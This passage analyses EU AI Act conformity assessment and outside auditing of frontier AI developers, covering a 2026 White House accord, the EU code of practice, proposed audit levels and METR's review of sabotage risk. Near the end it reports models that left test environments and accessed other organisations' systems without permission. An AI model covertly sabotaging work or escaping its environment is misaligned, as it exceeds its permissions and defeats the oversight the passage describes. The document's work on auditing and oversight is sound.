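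Researchers could look for template documents without access to companies' internal records, because providers must upload their instructions for use to the EU database, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. If the instructions for forty unrelated hiring tools contained the same paragraph on human oversight, the providers probably bought it from the same source.

### Management certificates as proof of safety

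ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. To get a certificate, a company shows an auditor that it has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. The standard sets no limit on how often a hiring tool may reject a good candidate. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate while selling an inaccurate product, much as PIP sold dangerous implants while its quality system was approved.

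Buyers will probably treat some of these certificates as proof that a product is safe. Zarrabi and colleagues heard that some companies made a similar mistake under the GDPR by treating staff training as proof of full compliance. Tenders could encourage this, because sales teams can use an AI certificate to reassure customers, as French companies did with their data protection officers.

The Act gives little support to this reading. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so a certificate creates no presumption that a provider meets any of the Act's requirements. Even EN 18286 creates a presumption only for quality management, so a provider whose CV tool fails its accuracy tests still breaks the law, whatever certificates it has.

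But the order in which the standards are coming out makes confusion more likely. For now, a company that wants to show customers something official can only point to a management standard. BSI's product page, *BS EN 18286:2026*, presents the standard as a way to "strengthen customer and investor confidence" and offers users of ISO/IEC 42001 a way to match their systems to the Act. BSI sells standards and certification, so it benefits when more companies use them. The matching helps a provider that already has good procedures, but a customer who sees two management standards on a website may conclude that someone has tested the product twice.

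The risk should fall once harmonised standards exist for accuracy, data and risk management, because buyers could then ask for test results. Until then, a hospital choosing between two diagnostic tools would learn more from running both on 500 of its own past scans than from comparing the suppliers' certificates.

### Slow uptake of official schemes

GDPR certificates arrived years late, as Luxembourg's two schemes showed, because each step had to wait for the one before. The AI Act has a similar sequence of standards, national authorities and assessors, and that sequence is already running late. The first harmonised standard took effect 26 months after the Act entered into force.

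GDPR certification is voluntary, so a company that finds a certificate too expensive can do without one. The AI Act's assessments are mandatory, and the maker of an AI-based medical device that needs a notified body can't legally sell it without a certificate. A shortage of assessors would therefore lead to queues, and the companies waiting would have a strong argument for another postponement. The EU accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it gave manufacturers of older medical devices several more years to move to the new rules.

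The outcome for biometric systems may be closer to what happened under the GDPR. Their providers will need notified bodies at first because the harmonised standards are missing. Once those standards cover every requirement, a provider that applies them in full can choose between assessment by a notified body and assessment by its own staff. Most will probably use their own staff, which is cheaper and avoids showing the training data to an outsider. Outside assessment of facial recognition could then become rarer as the standards improve, unless customers insist on it.

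The Commission can require notified bodies instead of self-assessment for other stand-alone systems, such as hiring or credit software. It first has to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors, so a shortage of assessors gives it a reason to wait.

### Why product rules could work better

The AI Act has some advantages over the GDPR. Its requirements apply before a product reaches the market, whereas data protection authorities often learn of a problem from a complaint or a leak. Importers and distributors must also check that a high-risk system has its CE marking and documents. Each has a commercial reason to refuse a product that could get it into trouble, so a provider must convince more than one party.

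AI systems are also easier to test than many of the practices that privacy law regulates. Suppose that a provider of facial recognition states that its software wrongly matches one in every 1,000 pairs of different people, and an authority tests 20,000 such pairs:

- Expected false matches: 20,000 ÷ 1,000 = 20
- Usual variation by chance: about √20 ≈ 4.5 either way
- False matches found: 60

The result exceeds the expected number by almost nine times the usual variation, so the provider's figure is wrong for the kind of photographs the authority used. A second laboratory could repeat the test with the same software and photographs, as engineering colleges repeated the pollution measurements in Gujarat.

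Hiring software is harder to test because there is no agreed list of who deserved the job, but some of its faults are easy to measure. A tester could submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and count how often the ranking changes. A standard could specify how to write the CVs and how many to use, so that results for different products are comparable.

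Rules need enforcement even when compliance is easy to check. It is simple to see whether a cookie banner has a reject button, yet most of the banners that Dimova and colleagues followed still lacked one in 2024. The AI Act also doesn't specify the most important number, which is how accurate a system must be. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the standards may end up explaining how to measure errors without saying how many are too many. A provider could then measure its product's errors correctly and still choose a very lenient limit.

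Under the amended Act, the Commission will generally be responsible for required third-party assessments of systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. This makes those assessments more independent, since a company can't shop around for a lenient assessor. The rule will cover few products at first, because most stand-alone systems don't need a third-party assessment.

For the other systems, authorities could do much of the checking after sale. They could choose products at random from the EU database and test them on their own sets of CVs and photographs, kept secret so that providers can't train their systems to pass. For most hiring tools, this would be the first required check by anyone other than the seller.

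## Outside auditors for the leading AI developers

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. A biased hiring tool harms the people who apply through it, but a frontier model could harm people who have never used it, for example by helping a criminal attack a power grid or make a chemical weapon. Six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 to watch for such dangers.

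### The White House accord

The promise comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the two-page text asks of each company:

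1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

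The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for the controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" have the board committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report.

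This order lets companies hire auditors a month before they have any standards for the auditors to apply. The companies will also write those standards themselves, as Facebook did for PwC's assessments. The Federal Trade Commission must approve Facebook's current assessor, but the reported terms of the accord give the government no similar power. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The reported commitments also don't include publishing the auditors' findings.

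The accord sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The dates do make the promise easier to check, because in January anyone can ask the six companies whom they hired. The accord also leaves open turning its measures into law later.

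### Testing a model, checking a company, certifying safety

An outsider could do three different jobs for an AI developer:

| Job | Question | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model | Can this model do something dangerous? | Access to the model, preferably including versions without safeguards |
| Check a company | Does the company follow its own safety policy? | Internal records, interviews with staff and access to the company's systems |
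| Certify safety | Is the remaining risk low enough? | All of the above, and an agreed limit on risk |

Suppose a developer's policy is to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to delay the release if the results are bad. A tester would run the test. Someone checking compliance would find out whether the company tested the version it sold and whether it waited for the results. A certifier would have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A company could follow a weak policy perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

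Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Testers can therefore prove that a model has a problem, but a good result may only mean that they missed one. The paper is the most detailed proposal for outside audits of frontier developers, though some of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate models and would gain from more auditing.

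The accord does not clearly distinguish between checking a company and testing its models. Under the September text, the auditor is supposed to assess whether the company's controls work, which means checking the company. The December statement describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like testing. One company could hire specialists to run a few tests, another could hire an accounting firm to review its procedures, and both could report that they had met the deadline.

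The US government also does some testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the government test powerful models. But *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release. Without the framework, the public cannot tell what a good test result means.

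### What the EU code and the state laws require

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. The code's chapter on safety and security covers models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones.

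A developer that signs the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess such a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions:

- The model is comparable to one already shown to be safe.
- The developer could not find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The second exception excuses a developer from outside testing when there is a shortage of evaluators. For medical devices that need a notified body, a shortage delays the product instead. The exception keeps a shortage from blocking every new model, but it also gives developers little reason to help more evaluators enter the field.

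Where the duty applies, the evaluators should receive adequate access, which can include a model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Those versions are useful because a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain the knowledge, and someone might get around the refusal.

The code is stricter about independence than the accord appears to be. Its text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. An evaluator that earned half its income from one developer would struggle to meet that definition. The code is less strict about checks on the company itself, requiring someone to assure the board that the company manages risk adequately, with support from internal audit and external assurance "as appropriate".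 A developer therefore has a fairly clear duty to let outsiders test its models, but more discretion over whether they examine how it makes decisions.

Not every developer has accepted these duties. According to Brundage and colleagues, neither Meta nor the Chinese companies had signed the code as of January 2026. Meta has since signed the American accord, which requires less.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also regulate frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues compared which risks these laws and the EU code address:

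| Risk | California and New York laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks | Partly | Fully |
| Behaviour the developer did not intend | Partly | Fully |
| Theft of models or data | Fully | Fully |
| Social harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot | Not covered | Partly |

The paper also finds few substantive standards in existing rules on frontier AI. Companies must generally have some kind of safety policy, but depending on the jurisdiction, it may not need to be detailed or meet particular criteria. Brundage and colleagues say legislators could add mandatory audits to existing transparency rules and whistleblower protections. An auditor can compare a company's conduct with its policy, but if the law sets no minimum for the policy, a company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less.

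### What outside reviewers have been able to see

One of the most developed outside reviews so far is by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage, or covertly undermine, the work people gave them. METR examined Anthropic's methods, test results, descriptions of safeguards and information about how customers used the models. It also saw an unredacted version of a relevant safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, a check that readers of PwC's reports on Facebook did not have.

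Brundage and colleagues consider this review one of the first frontier AI audits, though only at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Three of the paper's contributors work at METR. By their account, access in developers' trials with METR and Apollo Research, another non-profit evaluator, had not gone beyond the following:

- tests of the models over an ordinary online connection, including some versions without safeguards
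- the models' written reasoning
- a limited number of internal documents
- one interview with a member of staff
- private assurances from the company about specific claims

This is enough to find weak arguments in a company's risk report, but it offers little protection against a company that leaves something out. METR's later analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex-Max also relied on the company, using OpenAI's private statements about its plans to consider how its systems might develop beyond that model.

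OpenAI used outside reviewers differently for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The reviewers read early drafts of the company's risk assessment, which focused on whether further training could make the model more dangerous. They recommended changes before publication, when the company could still act on them. But reviewing an assessment does not show whether the company follows its safety policy the rest of the time.

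Evaluators also have little time, usually a few weeks at most and sometimes only days. Developers may limit how many questions evaluators can send, or invalidate earlier results by updating the model during the test. A busy service may switch to a weaker version without notice, so evaluators may test something other than the product customers use.

There is some evidence that outside testing changes products. Government institutes in the UK and the US tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Few studies of GDPR intermediaries have shown such a change in behaviour. It is unclear how many of the problems the developers would have found on their own, or whether the fixes prevented any harm.

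### Four levels of assurance

Audits can vary enormously in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose that every report should state how much confidence readers can have in it. Their levels run from a short review that mostly trusts the company to one that assumes the company may be cheating:

| Level | Method | What it could find | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks' work, relying heavily on the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in safeguards | $300,000 to $600,000 |
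| 2 | Several months' work, relying mainly on direct evidence | Careless practice and selective reporting of test results | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Continuous access to all company activities over several years | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training of models | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks built into hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Several million dollars a year |

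The paper acknowledges that its costs are rough guesses. It recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes level 3 as very difficult at present and level 4 as infeasible.

The difference between the first two levels matters especially for the accord. At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found that the model gave no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could repeat the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. Only the level 2 report would show whether the company's controls worked, as the September text calls for. An auditor that began on 31 December could finish a level 1 review by the end of January, but probably not a level 2 audit.

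None of the levels fully amounts to certifying a model as safe. Even an auditor with perfect access would need someone to decide how much risk is acceptable.

An audit's conclusions could also go out of date quickly. A GDPR certificate can last three years, but within weeks an AI developer may change a model, its safeguards or the tools it can use. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse or be reviewed after a significant change. That would help buyers who might otherwise rely on an old report, but auditors have not yet agreed which changes count as significant.

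### Who would pay, choose and oversee the auditor

The Gujarat experiment suggests that it matters who pays, chooses and checks the auditor. The arrangements for frontier AI differ on all three points.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Presumably the company | The company | A committee of the company's board |
| EU code | Not fixed, but the evaluator must not depend on the developer financially | The developer | The EU's AI Office supervises the developer |
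| Brundage and colleagues | Undecided, with several alternatives to the company | Undecided, with standard terms to discourage shopping around | A non-profit body whose standards need government approval |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, in the simplest version | The developer, from a list of licence holders | The government, which can withdraw a licence |

Brundage and colleagues model their oversight body on the one the United States created for auditors of listed companies after the Enron accounting scandal. Their proposed body would inspect audits and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They suggest that it could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would resemble Gujarat's re-checks.

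Their paper lists insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of money for auditors, but doesn't recommend a particular way to pay them. It calls for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the audited company. The accord has a deadline of December 31, 2026, and calls for the companies to hire the auditors.

The small number of developers makes independence harder to achieve. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A specialist that audited all six companies in the accord for equal fees, and did no other work, would exceed both limits with every client:

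share of income from each company = 1 ÷ 6 ≈ 16.7%

If an auditor had only two of the six companies as clients, each would provide 50% of its income. Auditors could take on other kinds of work, but the simplest solution is a common fund. By the paper's estimates, six level 2 audits would cost about $6 million, and repeating a fifth of the work would add $1.2 million. Split equally, the total of about $7.2 million would be $1.2 million per company, whatever its auditor found. Someone other than the companies would also have to assign the auditors, or the auditors would still have a reason to please the company that chose them.

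Insurers have a better motive than most others who might pay for an audit, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work mainly for ordinary losses from using AI, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. An insurer also cannot pay out more than it owns, so in a catastrophe its losses would be far smaller than society's.

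Licensed private verifiers would go further than auditors who report on a company's claims. Under the proposals that Brundage and colleagues summarise, governments would set a maximum level of risk for developers, and private organisations would find efficient ways to keep them below it. Verifiers might adapt to new technology faster than a government could rewrite its rules. Each verifier would also have a valuable licence to lose. However, if developers could choose between verifiers, a lenient one might attract more clients, as with the monitors of GDPR codes of conduct. To detect this leniency, the government would need the same scarce expertise as the verifiers.

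Some legislators and researchers have suggested protecting developers from certain lawsuits if they take steps such as accepting an audit. This could encourage reluctant companies to take part, but Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. Such an arrangement would also invite the symbolic compliance that Lauren Edelman described.

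### Why auditors could achieve more than under the GDPR

The GDPR covers millions of organisations, and most of them cannot afford much advice. The handful of companies that develop frontier AI in the United States could all pay for a thorough audit. Regulators could also read every audit report, whereas no data protection authority could read every impact assessment.

Skilled evaluators are scarce, but six companies would not need many. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ a few hundred people on frontier AI evaluation. Suppose that each audit takes eight specialists four months:

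6 companies × 8 specialists × 4/12 of a year = 16 full-time specialists

That is a small share of the existing workforce, though many of them already have other evaluations to do. The paper concludes that the field could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels but could not immediately meet demand for the highest ones. These evaluators also know how to test the product, whereas many privacy consultants and officers depend on engineers to tell them what a system does.

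Two teams can run the same tests on an exact copy of a frontier model, as they can with facial recognition software. If one team finds that the model can write working attack software and the other does not, they can compare their methods and repeat the test. An oversight body could use such comparisons to learn which auditors miss serious problems. The comparison works only if the developer gives both teams the same version and enough time.

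### What could make the audits another form of paperwork

The biggest obstacle is that the developer controls access. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may not get to see the next model, even if the company has already paid in full. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Some company reports do not name the outside participants. A group of evaluators has responded with a common standard under which they disclose who did the work, how much access they had and what limits applied to publication. These disclosures would help readers recognise a weak audit, but the standard cannot force a company to open its records.

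Evaluators may also fear lawsuits from companies that dispute their findings. The paper proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. This is reasonable, since a company's staff know its systems best, but it also means outsiders will still depend on them for information.

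Unsettled standards are another problem. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify, and that their policies often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk. When duties under the Digital Services Act were vague, auditors mostly accepted the platforms' own definitions. Auditors under the accord could easily do the same with each company's "minimum internal standards", so all six companies could receive clean reports despite being held to different standards.

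There is also no agreed way to measure the risk of a catastrophe, and experience will not provide one soon. Suppose that auditors examine six companies for five years and no catastrophe occurs. That is 30 company-years without a disaster. If each company had a 9.5% chance of causing one every year, independently of the others, there would still be a 5% chance of such a quiet record:

(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

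Five quiet years would therefore not rule out a yearly risk of almost one in ten at each company, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a risk of one in 1,000 at the same confidence level would take about 3,000 company-years, or 500 years with six companies. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, although the models keep becoming more capable.

Smaller incidents are a more practical measure. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models left test environments, reached the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Developers that follow the EU code must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. However, closer monitoring raises the number of incidents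 recorded, as it does with data breaches.

A fairer test of the auditors would examine the audit that preceded each incident. If a model escaped from a test environment, investigators could find out whether the auditor had examined that environment, and whether it had warned the company or approved the control that failed. The companies would have to give investigators the full audit reports, including unpublished ones.
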